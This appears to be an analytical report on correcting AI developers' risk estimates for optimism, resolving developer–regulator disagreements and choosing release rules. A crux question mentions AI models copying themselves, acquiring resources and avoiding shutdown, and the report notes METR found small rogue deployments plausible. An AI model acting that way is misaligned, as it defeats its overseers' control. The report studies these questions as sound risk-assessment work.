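The expected cost is now £139 million, plus £0.9 million for managing the risks. An independent reviewer should verify the evidence before planners apply any reduction. This check would be just as useful for AI, where a developer may want credit for a safeguard that does not yet run everywhere.

HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works in pounds instead, subtracting the cost of prevented problems from the adjustment for optimism. A £100 million project starts with a £66 million adjustment. Planners then spend £10 million to prevent a problem that would have cost £30 million, which raises the basic cost to £110 million and cuts the adjustment to £36 million. Subtracting the whole £30 million seems too generous unless the problem was certain to occur. If it had a 50% chance, preventing it would save £15 million on average, and £51 million of the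 adjustment should remain. Otherwise a sponsor could shrink the adjustment by listing expensive but unlikely problems and preventing them cheaply.

### A railway at 50% and 80% confidence

A single percentage for each project type gives no indication of how much overruns vary. Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, used the whole distribution of past overruns, a method known as *reference-class forecasting*:

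1. Choose a class of past projects that is large enough for statistics but similar enough to the new one.
2. Record how far each project's final cost exceeded its budget at approval, and put the overruns in order.
3. Place the new project in that distribution and choose how certain the budget has to be. For 80% certainty, the adjustment is the overrun that 80% of past projects did not exceed.

The planner takes an "outside view", looking at how similar railways turned out rather than trying to guess which problems the new one will have. Flyvbjerg thought at least ten past projects were normally needed, and acknowledged that the third step requires judgment, which can reintroduce optimism.

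If planners estimate that a metro line will cost £300 million, they can use the outcomes of past rail projects to correct for optimism. Flyvbjerg had data on 46 rail projects, three of them British. The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) uses 355, 18 of them British.

| Chance of staying within budget | 2004 adjustment | Budget | 2020 adjustment | Budget |
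|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | £420 million | 19% | £357 million |
| 80% | 57% | £471 million | 60% | £480 million |

Flyvbjerg's guidance lists £504 million as the budget for 80% certainty, but that figure is for 90% certainty, where the adjustment is 68%. The larger data set cut the adjustment for 50% certainty by more than half and barely changed the one for 80%. The choice of past projects can therefore change a budget by tens of millions of pounds, even when planners follow the method.

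The adjustment for 80% certainty also depends on the project's stage. It is 121% when the government first considers a rail project, which would make the budget £663 million. The adjustment for 50% certainty is 19% at every stage. More detailed planning seems to reduce the largest overruns without making the typical estimate more accurate.

A government that funds many projects needs the average overrun, because it has to pay for the occasional disaster as well as the typical project. In the 2020 data the average is 30% for rail and 42% for IT, although the median IT project finished on budget. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, recommend using the average to set contingencies. The 2020 update leaves out the most extreme 5% of projects at each end. They question this because extreme overruns are an important part of the risk. Their objection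 would be even stronger for AI catastrophes, where extreme outcomes are most of what a risk figure measures.

### Whether the corrections work

The 2020 update cites several studies in which reference-class forecasting was more accurate than conventional methods, including one of 420 building projects in Turkey. But Oxford Global Projects, the firm that wrote the update, now holds Flyvbjerg's database, so it is not a neutral judge of the method. De Reyck and colleagues, who reviewed the update for the department, agreed that the method suits early planning but wanted better evidence from a comparison of its forecasts with outturns since 2004. They could not repeat the analysis because the data were confidential. They also thought the Treasury's 200% figure for IT might never have been accurate.

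A note by the Department for Transport reports that cost estimates for British rail projects that included the adjustments and contingencies then in use were reasonably accurate, with average cost growth of only 7%. This does not show that planners had become less optimistic, since their uncorrected estimates could have been as low as before.

A common objection is that overruns have causes other than optimism. Sponsors may deliberately understate costs to win approval, or governments may add features after approving a project. In the Treasury's breakdown for non-standard buildings, 13% of the cost adjustment comes from economic conditions and 11% from disputes and claims. GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in the mid-2000s that poor estimating was not the main cause of cost growth in military space programs, where the cost of one satellite system had risen from $4 billion to over $10 billion.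 GAO mostly blamed starting programs before anyone knew whether they were achievable, which happened largely because of pressure to secure funding.

A 40% adjustment works equally well for honest optimism and for deliberate understatement, as long as future estimates are too low by as much as past ones were. But sponsors who know about the adjustment may lower their estimates to offset it. A sponsor who wants a £300 million budget and expects officials to add 40% can submit an estimate of £214 million. If officials respond by raising the percentage for everyone, they penalize sponsors who submitted honest figures. Basing the adjustment on each organization's own past errors, as the Green Book recommends, is fairer, although an organization with few projects will have too little data.

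Flyvbjerg also warned that some projects will get more money than they need, and that managers who regard the adjustment as theirs to spend may control costs less tightly. He recommended making local sponsors share the cost of overruns where possible. Under the current Green Book, the organization typically addresses this by keeping the contingency out of the project's budget and using the figure to plan its reserves.

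### Scoring AI developers' smaller predictions

For AI, a reviewer would have to score smaller predictions that can be checked within months, such as when a model will reach a dangerous capability or how long a safeguard will hold. The reviewer could then use the errors to correct similar predictions.

Dates are easier to correct, because a percentage correction works on a length of time as it does on a cost. In construction the correction lengthens the predicted time, but here it shortens it, because an AI developer that is optimistic about safety expects dangerous capabilities to arrive later than they do. Suppose that half of the capabilities in a developer's record arrived within 65% of the predicted time, and one fifth within 40%. If the developer now predicts that a capability is 20 months away, the corrected date is 13 months away at 50% confidence. A regulator that wants 80% confidence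 of having safeguards ready in time should plan to have them ready within eight months.

Predictions that are still open have to stay in the record. Capabilities that have already arrived are disproportionately those that arrived early, so scoring only the predictions about them would make the developer look more optimistic than it was.

Few existing statements would qualify for such a record. Anthropic's February 2026 staff survey looked only three months ahead, which is short enough to score, but its lowest answer, "under 50%", was too vague. Developers would have to give numbers and specify in advance what counts as success. Until one of them had a long enough record, a reviewer could pool several developers' predictions, as British public bodies can use one another's forecast errors.

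### Why probabilities need a correction to the odds

A percentage increase that works for costs can give impossible results for probabilities. Adding 60% to a cost of £80 million gives £128 million, but adding 60% to a probability of 80% gives 128%. The result can also depend on whether the estimate is expressed as a chance of failure or a chance of success. If a developer gives a safeguard a 10% chance of failing, tripling that chance leaves a 70% chance that it holds, while dividing the 90% chance of holding by three leaves 30%.

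Correcting the odds avoids both problems. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p ÷ (1 − p). A reviewer multiplies the odds by a correction factor k and converts the result back into a probability:

corrected probability = kp ÷ (1 − p + kp)

| Stated probability | Probability tripled | Odds tripled (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
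| 2% | 6% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 150% | 75% |
| 90% | 270% | 96% |

Correcting the odds gives the same result whether a forecast is worded as a chance of failing or a chance of holding. Tripling the odds of failing raises a 10% chance to 25%, and dividing the odds of holding by three lowers a 90% chance to 75%. For very small probabilities, correcting the odds gives almost the same answer as multiplying the probability, so the choice of method matters little for a final risk figure of 0.1%. It matters a lot for the larger probabilities that make up most of a track record.

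The factor k comes from the record. Suppose a developer gave each of 40 safeguards a 10% chance of failing within six months, and 10 of them failed. The stated odds were 1 to 9, and the actual odds were 10 to 30:

k = (10 ÷ 30) ÷ (1 ÷ 9) = 3

If the stated probabilities differ, the reviewer chooses the k that makes the corrected probabilities add up to the number of failures. Even with 40 predictions, ten failures are compatible with a true failure rate of about 13% to 41%, so k could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3. If several safeguards failed for the same reason, the range would be wider.

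The developer could earn a lower k the way British planners earn a lower percentage. If the developer eliminated the cause of five of the ten failures, for example by running its filters on every platform, and an inspector confirmed this, the other five would give odds of 5 to 35 and a k of about 1.3.

This correction is as easy to game as the one for costs. A developer that expects a k of 3 can divide its odds by three before publishing them. The next set of outcomes would reveal this, but the developer may have released the model by then. A developer could also fill its record with easy predictions, so the reviewer should choose which predictions count and score each kind separately.

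Officials can correct the estimated total cost of a construction project because they know the total costs of past projects. An AI developer has a track record for only some of the factors in its risk estimate. In the invented misuse model, a k of 3 would raise the chance of getting past the safeguards from 2% to 5.8%, and the risk figure from 0.1% to about 0.3%. Also applying that k to the chances of completing the work and of causing a catastrophe would raise the risk to about 2.1%, above the 1% threshold. The developer may well have been equally optimistic about all three, but a reviewer can't establish that from its record on safeguards. The reviewer should therefore publish both results and explain that only the 0.3% figure comes from correcting just the factor with a track record.

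## Finding out why two estimates differ

Correcting a developer's figure for past errors can still leave it far from anyone else's. In the invented misuse model, the developer puts the risk at 0.1% a year and the reviewer puts it at 2%, which is 20 times as high. Part of such a gap may be a misunderstanding, and a test may be able to settle another part. The two sides should therefore work through the gap in a fixed order before anyone decides which figure to act on:

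1. Check that both figures concern the same harm, period and systems.
2. Compare the models factor by factor, and calculate how much of the gap each factor explains.
3. For the factors that explain most, compare the evidence and look for a test that both sides would accept.
4. Discuss differences in general outlook last, such as how far to trust theoretical arguments.

This order puts the work that takes the least effort first and keeps people from debating their outlooks when they differ only in how they define the harm. The working paper *Why They Disagree* similarly sorts podcast arguments about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. A moral premise, such as how much future generations matter, affects how much risk to accept but should not change a probability. Someone whose figure depends on a moral premise is probably answering a different question.

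### The same harm, period and systems

Suppose the reviewer had published the 2% a year as a five-year risk of about 9.5%. That would look 95 times as high as the developer's 0.1%, but a factor of almost five would come from the longer period alone. The two figures can also cover different systems, for example if only the reviewer counts the platforms where contractors use the models without filters. Both problems are easy to fix once each side has written down what its figure covers.

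It is harder to agree on what counts as caused by AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median expert attributed about two thirds of this century's total catastrophic risk to AI, assuming AI progresses rapidly. Forecasters who gave AI a higher share argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while those who gave it a lower share treated the other dangers as separate. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same events and still report different figures for AI. In the misuse model, the two sides would have to agree whether an attack counts if the attacker used the developer's model only to translate a paper.

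### How much each factor explains

If a model multiplies its factors, a logarithmic scale divides the gap cleanly, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

share of the gap = ln(reviewer's value ÷ developer's value) ÷ ln(reviewer's figure ÷ developer's figure)

For the safeguards, this is ln 5 ÷ ln 20 = 1.61 ÷ 3.00, or 54%.

| Risk factor | Developer | Reviewer | Ratio | Share of the gap |
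|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors who try, per year | 20 | 40 | 2 | 23% |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5 | 54% |
| Chance of completing the work | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2 | 23% |
| Chance that the result is catastrophic | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0% |

The calculation is more complicated when the models have different structures. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests putting your own probabilities into the other person's model. Suppose the reviewer's model also assumes that one attacker a year is a contractor with unfiltered access, which raises the reviewer's figure to 2.45%. With the developer's values, the reviewer's model gives about 0.35%. The extra route therefore multiplies the developer's figure by about 3.5 but the reviewer's by only 1.2, because the reviewer already expects more attackers to get through.

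The missing route explains 39% of the gap if the two sides add it before they change any values, and 6% if they add it afterward. Neither order is more correct, so they should report both numbers or their average of about 23%.

### A test that both sides accept

Disagreement about the safeguards explains more than half of the gap, so suppose the two sides agree to have 200 realistic testers try to get past them, and 12 succeed, a rate of 6%. The developer's value implied 4 successes and the reviewer's implied 20, so both were wrong. If both adopt 6%, the developer's figure rises to 0.3%, the reviewer's falls to 1.2%, and the gap shrinks from a factor of 20 to a factor of 4.

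Each side may have reasons for its earlier value and not want to discard it completely. If each gives that value as much weight as a trial of 50 people, the developer ends up at 5.2% and the reviewer at 6.8%, and the overall gap is a factor of 5.2. A side that hardly moves must have much stronger evidence than it has shown, or an objection to the trial. Objections are more credible when raised before the result is known, so the two sides should agree in advance on who the testers are and what counts as success.

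The rest of the gap comes from the number of attackers and their chance of completing the work, for which evidence is scarcer. Even if the two sides share all their evidence, they may still disagree. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites Robert Aumann's proof that rational people with identical prior beliefs must agree once their estimates and their rationality are common knowledge, but notes that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful. People with different priors can reach different estimates from the same evidence without either side hiding anything or making a mistake.

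### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the 2022 forecasting tournament did little to change the views of specialists or superforecasters. To find out why, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024) organized an *adversarial collaboration*, a joint project in which opponents try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. It had 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers familiar with AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

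The project ran for eight weeks in 2023, and its main forecast was the chance that by 2100 AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Pairs of opponents summarized each other's views on video calls and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would bring them closer together. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

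| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| The same, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The debate accounted for little of even the small change in the first two rows. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because of how policymakers and the public were reacting to AI, at a time when GPT-4 had just come out.

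The other rows show how much the definition matters. The last two count extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being as bad outcomes. With this wider definition and a thousand-year period, a gap of more than 150 times almost disappears. The two groups therefore disagree less about whether AI will eventually do enormous harm than about how soon it will happen and how complete it will be. This is little help to someone assessing next year's models, who mainly needs to know how soon. Also, nobody has a record of forecasting a thousand years ahead.

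### Scoring a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 candidate questions, most of them about events by 2030. They spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four. For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and their risk estimate if it did. The researchers calculated the estimate if it did not:

risk if no = (current risk − chance of yes × risk if yes) ÷ (1 − chance of yes)

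They then used two scores. The *value of information* measures how much, on average, the answer to a question should change one person's belief. The *value of discrimination* measures how much it should change the disagreement between two people. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. These are the answers of the pair of opponents whose score on this question was the median.

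| | Skeptic | Concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two probabilities of a yes into about 22%, using the geometric mean of the odds. They report an expected gap of 21.48 points, about 5% smaller than before. A simple weighted average of the last two gaps gives a slightly different figure, about 21.7, probably because their measure of disagreement is logarithmic.

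Nearly all the convergence comes from the concerned person becoming less worried if the answer is no. The amount of convergence also depends on whose probability of a yes is right. If the concerned person's 31.5% is right, the average gap afterward is still 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster cannot expect evidence to move their estimate in a known direction. If the skeptic's 15% is right, the average gap is 20.9 points. Resolving this crux can therefore correct a mistake about how likely the evidence is, but most of the disagreement is about what the evidence would mean.

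In the same study's hypothetical example of a very good crux, one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth and under 1% if it does not. Almost all their disagreement is about whether the growth will happen, so learning whether it does would remove over 99% of it. When the researchers asked the actual participants about explosive growth by 2070, ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four saw no effect. For the typical pair of participants, learning whether the growth happens would widen the gap between their estimates.

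For each group, the most informative question about 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Skeptics would learn most if the median superforecaster came to put extinction from AI at 5% or more. The concerned group would learn most if three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, but this would not change the median skeptic's estimate. A developer and a reviewer should therefore avoid cruxes that depend on the judgment of experts whom only one side trusts.

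The 5% is rough. It comes from a small group, and the same question would close 23% of the gap for one pair but widen it for some others. Conditional forecasts can also change a lot with more thought. Participants considered what they would believe if AI killed increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about ten minutes, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe in that case at 37%. After about an hour on a fuller version of the question, the median was 17%, below the group's original 25%.

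The METR question may also be hard to settle. One skeptic pointed out that a yes answer could mean AI only barely had the abilities. The two sides could easily disagree about whether the small rogue deployments that METR found plausible in spring 2026 would count. A crux for a developer's figure should specify a numerical result, such as the share of 50 attempts in which an agent keeps a copy of itself running for a week.

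### What may lie beneath the gap

To explain the disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues point to different expectations about how soon AI will far surpass humans at everything, how often it will develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans in most economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450. Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation, because each group could summarize the other's best arguments well.

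They also see a difference in outlook that goes beyond AI. Both groups multiplied the probabilities of a long chain of events, but for different outcomes. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that extinction requires many unlikely steps. Concerned participants thought that survival requires many things to go right, since extinctions have often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species.

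Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* challenged part of this explanation. The concerned group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. One reader objected that this is a general outlook only if the group reasons the same way about other subjects, and that it could be special pleading if they do so only for AI. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with precedent must rely on theory, whatever their usual habits. Asking the same people about unrelated risks would help settle this, and the institute lists similar work among its ideas for future research.

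More simply, a reviewer can ask each side what value it would have given a disputed factor before seeing any evidence about this developer. If one starting value is already twice the other, as with the final values for completing the work, more discussion of the developer's tests is unlikely to help.

### Finding better questions

The adversarial collaboration may have missed good cruxes. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more systematic way to find informative questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for events with at least a 10% chance of happening that would substantially change their estimate of extinction risk from AI. An event could depend on an earlier one, so the answers formed a tree. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions, which eight superforecasters rated.

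They compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions about events by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The most informative of the 13 was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. Knowing the answer would give a forecaster about 6% of what they would gain from knowing whether AI causes extinction, compared with 0.3% for the best popular question.

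The eight raters were relatively skeptical, so these scores do not show that the questions would bring two camps together. Experts also seemed to learn more than superforecasters from questions about whether AI systems are aligned, though the samples were too small to be sure. The method takes a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview. That smaller number would suit a dispute over one developer's figure. An interviewer could ask each side to name an event that is at least 10% likely in the next year and would double or halve that side's estimate, then have both sides forecast both events.

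### Totals that agree by accident

Two matching figures need the same examination as two that differ. Suppose a second reviewer of the misuse model expects only 4 attackers a year but gives each a 0.10 chance of getting past the safeguards, and otherwise uses the developer's values. The result is 0.1%, the same as the developer's, because the reviewer assumes a fifth as many attackers but gives each five times the chance. When the trial puts that chance at 0.06, the developer's figure rises to 0.3% and the reviewer's falls to 0.06%. Comparing the factors before the trial would have shown that the two disagreed about the risk.

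The survey for GovAI's model of computer worms showed a similar pattern. Halstead and Righetti report that their own overall estimates were broadly the same order of magnitude as those of the median expert and median superforecaster. But people disagreed substantially, within and between the groups, about how willing states are to release such worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. Respondents had read an earlier version of the report, which may have brought their overall estimates closer together.

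Disagreements about the parts of an estimate matter because they affect which precautions make sense. Respondents also considered keeping the AI model proprietary with safeguards, and giving vetted defenders a four-month head start before anyone could download it. The median expert and superforecaster thought either policy would reduce the risk, but opinions on how much varied widely. Several respondents doubted four months would be enough. Others noted that safeguards would mainly hinder less skilled attackers. Someone who thinks most of the risk comes from states should therefore expect safeguards to help less than someone who has the same total estimate but thinks most of the risk comes from amateurs.

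### When to stop

Full agreement is rarely a realistic goal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One scholar said the studies had shown when each side's intuition holds, which is useful even if nobody concedes.

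The two sides should stop trying to explain the difference when neither can name affordable evidence that would arrive before the decision and noticeably change its figure. They should stop sooner if people start revising their numbers but can't say why. Such changes probably come from fatigue, politeness or pressure from whoever wants a single answer.

As with the Pentagon's two cost estimates, the developer and the reviewer should not have to agree on one number, because pressure to agree can hide their disagreement from readers. After the safeguard trial, the developer estimates the risk at 0.3% and the reviewer at 1.2%. If they compromised on the geometric mean, 0.6%, a regulator with a risk threshold of 1% would never learn that the reviewer's estimate was above it. If the reviewer gave in and adopted 0.3%, readers would take the matching figures for independent confirmation.

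Each side should publish its original figure, its final figure, the reason for every change and a breakdown of the remaining gap. In the misuse model, half of that gap comes from the number of attackers and half from their chance of completing an attack. The breakdown should also list untested values that both sides use, such as the 0.05 chance that a completed attack is catastrophic, because an error in one of these would move both figures equally and leave the gap unchanged.

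## Deciding when the figures still conflict

The decision about a release may be due before a safeguard trial is finished. Suppose the reviewer in the invented misuse model is a regulator, and the law requires a delay for any release that carries a risk above 1% a year. The developer still puts the risk at 0.1% and the regulator at 2%. The rule for turning these figures into one decision should be fixed in advance, because a decision-maker who chooses the rule after seeing the figures can also choose the outcome.

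### Seven rules

| Rule | Figure used | Outcome at a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's figure stands unless refuted | 0.1% | Release |
| Regulator's figure prevails | 2% | Delay |
| Higher figure counts | 2% | Delay |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.05% | Delay |
| Geometric mean | 0.45% | Release |
| Floor at 72.5% of the regulator's figure | 1.45% | Delay |
| Large gap triggers more testing or an arbiter | None yet | Wait |

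Several of these rules have precedents in banking. The Federal Reserve's stress test gives the regulator's figure priority, and the largest American banks have to meet the stricter of two capital calculations. The floor also comes from banking, but here it limits how far a developer's figure can fall below the regulator's. AI developers mostly operate under the first rule today, since their own executives approve their figures.

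A rule that the regulator's figure prevails and a rule that the higher figure counts give different results only when the developer's figure is higher. This can happen because a developer may know about an incident before the regulator does.

The two means fall on opposite sides of the 1% threshold, and the arithmetic mean is only just above it. If the regulator had estimated 1.9%, the arithmetic mean would have been exactly 1%. The geometric mean would have reached 1% only if the regulator had estimated 10%.

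### What each mistake costs

The 1% threshold may itself be wrong for the decision. Suppose a year's delay costs $2 billion in lost revenue and lost benefits to users, and prevents that year's risk of a $500 billion catastrophe. Delay pays if

probability × $500 billion > $2 billion

which is true above 0.4%. The geometric mean, at 0.45%, now favors delay as well, and only the developer's own figure favors release. A threshold of 1% would suit a delay that cost $5 billion.

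This assumes that delay removes the whole risk. If half of the attackers would use a rival's model instead, delay prevents only half of the harm and the break-even point rises to 0.8%. If delay prevents less than a fifth of the harm, even the regulator's 2% estimate doesn't justify delay.

The same numbers give the cost of being wrong in either direction.

| Expected cost | If 0.1% is right | If 2% is right |
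|---|---|---|
| Release | $0.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Delay | $2 billion | $2 billion |

A false alarm wastes $1.5 billion and a missed danger wastes $8 billion, so delay is the cheaper choice if the regulator has more than about a 16% chance of being right (1.5 ÷ 9.5). But if the AI model would speed up medical research so much that a year's delay cost $8 billion, a false alarm would waste $7.5 billion and a missed danger only $2 billion. The regulator would need a 79% chance of being right for delay to be cheaper.

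A missed danger is easier to notice than a false alarm. After a catastrophe everyone knows somebody missed a danger, but nobody can observe the treatments a delayed model would have helped find. A regulator may therefore worry too little about false alarms. A developer has the opposite bias, because it loses revenue when a model is delayed but would bear only a small part of a $500 billion loss.

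### Averaging probabilities

Statisticians call the weighted arithmetic mean a *linear pool*. The *geometric pool* is a weighted geometric mean of the odds, which for small probabilities is almost the same as a geometric mean of the probabilities. If w is the regulator's weight, then

linear pool: p = w × p(regulator) + (1 − w) × p(developer)

geometric pool: odds = odds(regulator)^w × odds(developer)^(1−w)

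The linear pool suits a decision-maker who thinks one of the two models is right but doesn't know which. In that case w is the chance that the regulator is right, and the formula follows from ordinary probability theory. The pool also gives the correct average cost. With equal weights, releasing the AI model costs $5.25 billion on average, halfway between $0.5 billion and $10 billion.

Linear pools also give the same total however the harm is divided. Suppose the developer divides its 0.1% into 0.02% for biological attacks and 0.08% for cyberattacks, while the regulator divides its 2% into 1.8% and 0.2%. The arithmetic means are 0.91% and 0.14%, which add up to the original 1.05%. The geometric means are about 0.19% and 0.13%, which add up to 0.32%, whereas the geometric mean of the undivided figures is 0.45%. Splitting the harm has moved the total below the 0.4% break-even point, although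 neither side has changed its own total. Splitting can never raise the sum of the geometric means, so a developer would have an incentive to ask for more categories.

The geometric pool's advantage is that it gives the same result whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling. Suppose investigators discover something that is 50 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. If each side updates its own figure first, the developer's rises to 4.8% and the regulator's to 51%, and the arithmetic mean is 28%. If they average first and then update the 1.05%, the result is 35%. The geometric pool gives 18% either way. Under a linear pool, the two sides could therefore end up arguing about whether to average or update first.

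Adjusting the weights fixes this problem. The weights in a linear pool should reflect how likely each model is to be right, and the discovery is also evidence about that. The regulator's model gave the discovery a higher probability, so the regulator should get more weight afterward. With the right adjustment, the linear pool gives 35% in both orders. No similar adjustment fixes the geometric pool's failure to add up. For a decision about expected costs, the linear pool seems the better default.

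Equal weights are hard to defend in either case. With a 1% threshold, the linear pool leads to delay if the regulator's weight is above 47%, and the geometric pool does if it is above 77%. Nobody can measure a weight that precisely. A decision-maker could base the weights on how well each side predicted past safeguard tests, but should set them before seeing the figures.

### When the evidence overlaps

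Both pools always give a result between the two figures, which can be badly wrong if the two sides have different evidence. Suppose they began with the same estimate, then each studied separate evidence that is independent once you know whether a catastrophe will happen. The correct combination is

combined odds = odds(developer) × odds(regulator) ÷ starting odds

The published figures are 0.1% and 2%. If both estimators started at 5%, each found reassuring evidence, and their combined evidence lowers the risk estimate to about 0.04%. If both started at 0.05%, each found worrying evidence, and the combined estimate is about 3.9%.

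However, multiplying the odds like this counts any shared evidence twice. A regulator that relies on the developer's test results shares much of the developer's evidence. If both sides have seen exactly the same evidence, they disagree only about what it means, and averaging is more reasonable. Each side should therefore publish its starting estimate and a list of its evidence, so that the decision-maker can see how much overlaps.

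Overlap also matters when there are more than two figures. If the developer commissions three consultants who reuse its tests and also arrive at 0.1%, the average of all five figures is 0.48%, less than half the original 1.05%, even though the consultants have added almost no information. It would be better to give each separate body of evidence one weight and divide that weight among the estimates that rely on it.

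### Acting on the worst plausible probability

Some decision theorists doubt that anyone should reduce such a disagreement to a single probability. People usually prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls rather than one with an unknown mixture, whichever color they have to bet on. No single probability can explain this, because at least one color must have a 50% chance or better in the unknown urn. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a theory that allows for this preference. The decision-maker holds a set C of probabilities and judges each option by its worst expected result:

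value of an option = lowest expected payoff under any probability in C

The rule chooses the option with the highest worst-case expected value. If C contains every probability from 0.1% to 2%, releasing the AI model has a worst-case expected cost of $10 billion and delay costs $2 billion, so the rule chooses delay. In simple cases like this one, the rule amounts to using the higher risk figure.

The usual objection is that the most pessimistic model alone determines the result. Fifty carefully built models with estimates of 0.1% have no effect if the set includes a single model with an estimate of 2%. If a critic then gets a 5% model admitted, the worst expected cost of release rises to $25 billion, even if nobody else finds the new model convincing. The theory does not help much with choosing the set, because Gilboa and Schmeidler infer it from one person's preferences and do not explain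 how a committee should choose it.

A regulator could answer part of the objection by accepting only models with published risk factors that have also done reasonably well on past tests. If 12 of 200 testers got past the safeguards, the regulator would exclude a model that had predicted half would. But this works only for factors that somebody can test, and the most pessimistic models may be pessimistic about the untestable ones.

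The rule does not always favor delay, because delay has a worst case too. Suppose delay might let a less careful rival take the lead, raising the risk of the same catastrophe by as much as 3 percentage points. The worst expected cost of delay is then $17 billion ($2 billion plus $15 billion for the added risk), and the rule favors release. A developer could exploit this by suggesting an alarming consequence of delay that nobody can rule out, so arguments for release need the same scrutiny as arguments that release is dangerous.

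A milder version puts some weight on the worst probability and the rest on the best. With two figures, this is the same as a linear pool, and with the original costs it favors delay when the weight on the worst is above 16%. With more figures, it ignores the figures between the extremes, which makes an ordinary weighted average more attractive.

### How each side could game the rules

| Rule | The developer could | The regulator could |
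|---|---|---|
| Developer's figure stands | Withhold the evidence that a refutation needs | Treat any open question as a refutation |
| Regulator's figure prevails | Train its models to do well on the regulator's tests | Overstate the risk to avoid blame |
| Higher figure counts | State a low number at no cost | Overstate the risk |
| Arithmetic mean | Commission more low estimates | State 5% instead of 2% |
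| Geometric mean | State 0.01%, or split the harm into categories | State more than 10% |
| Floor | Train its models to do well on the regulator's tests | State more than 1.38%, which always forces a delay |
| Large gap triggers testing | Move its figure just inside the limit | Exaggerate to force a test |

The two means are vulnerable to opposite kinds of exaggeration. A developer that states 0.01% instead of 0.1% cuts the geometric mean from 0.45% to 0.14% but hardly changes the arithmetic mean. Even stating zero would lower the arithmetic mean only to half of the regulator's figure, which is exactly 1% here and just low enough to avoid a delay. High numbers have much more effect on the arithmetic mean, so a decision-maker who uses it should watch the regulator more closely.

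An arbiter who tends to split the difference encourages both sides to exaggerate. American baseball addresses this in salary disputes by making the arbitrators choose one of the two offers. Suppose an arbiter privately thinks the risk is 0.6%. The developer's 0.1% is too low by a factor of 6 and the regulator's 2% is too high by a factor of 3.3, so the arbiter picks 2%. The developer would have won with 0.3%. This rule gives both sides a reason to be moderate, but it also encourages them to guess the arbiter's opinion instead of reporting their own, so they should publish their figures before they know who the arbiter is.

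More testing is often worth the wait. Suppose each side is equally likely to be right, so the best choice without a test is to delay for a year. A one-month test that settled the question with certainty would have an even chance of showing that the remaining eleven months were unnecessary, which would save about $690 million on average. A real test would be less conclusive, but it could be expensive and still save more than it costs.

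### Who has to prove it

The law usually decides whether an AI model is available while a test runs by giving one side the burden of proof. This choice can matter more than the formula for combining the figures.

Suppose a judge thinks the regulator has a 40% chance of being right. The average risk is then 0.86%, or $4.3 billion in expected harm, so a $2 billion delay is worthwhile. But if the regulator has to show that its figure is more likely right than wrong, it loses and the release goes ahead. Putting the burden on the developer can instead block a release when delay isn't worthwhile. If the developer had to show with 90% confidence that its own figure was right, a 12% chance that the regulator was right would be enough to stop the release, even though the expected harm would be $1.6 billion, less than the cost of the delay.

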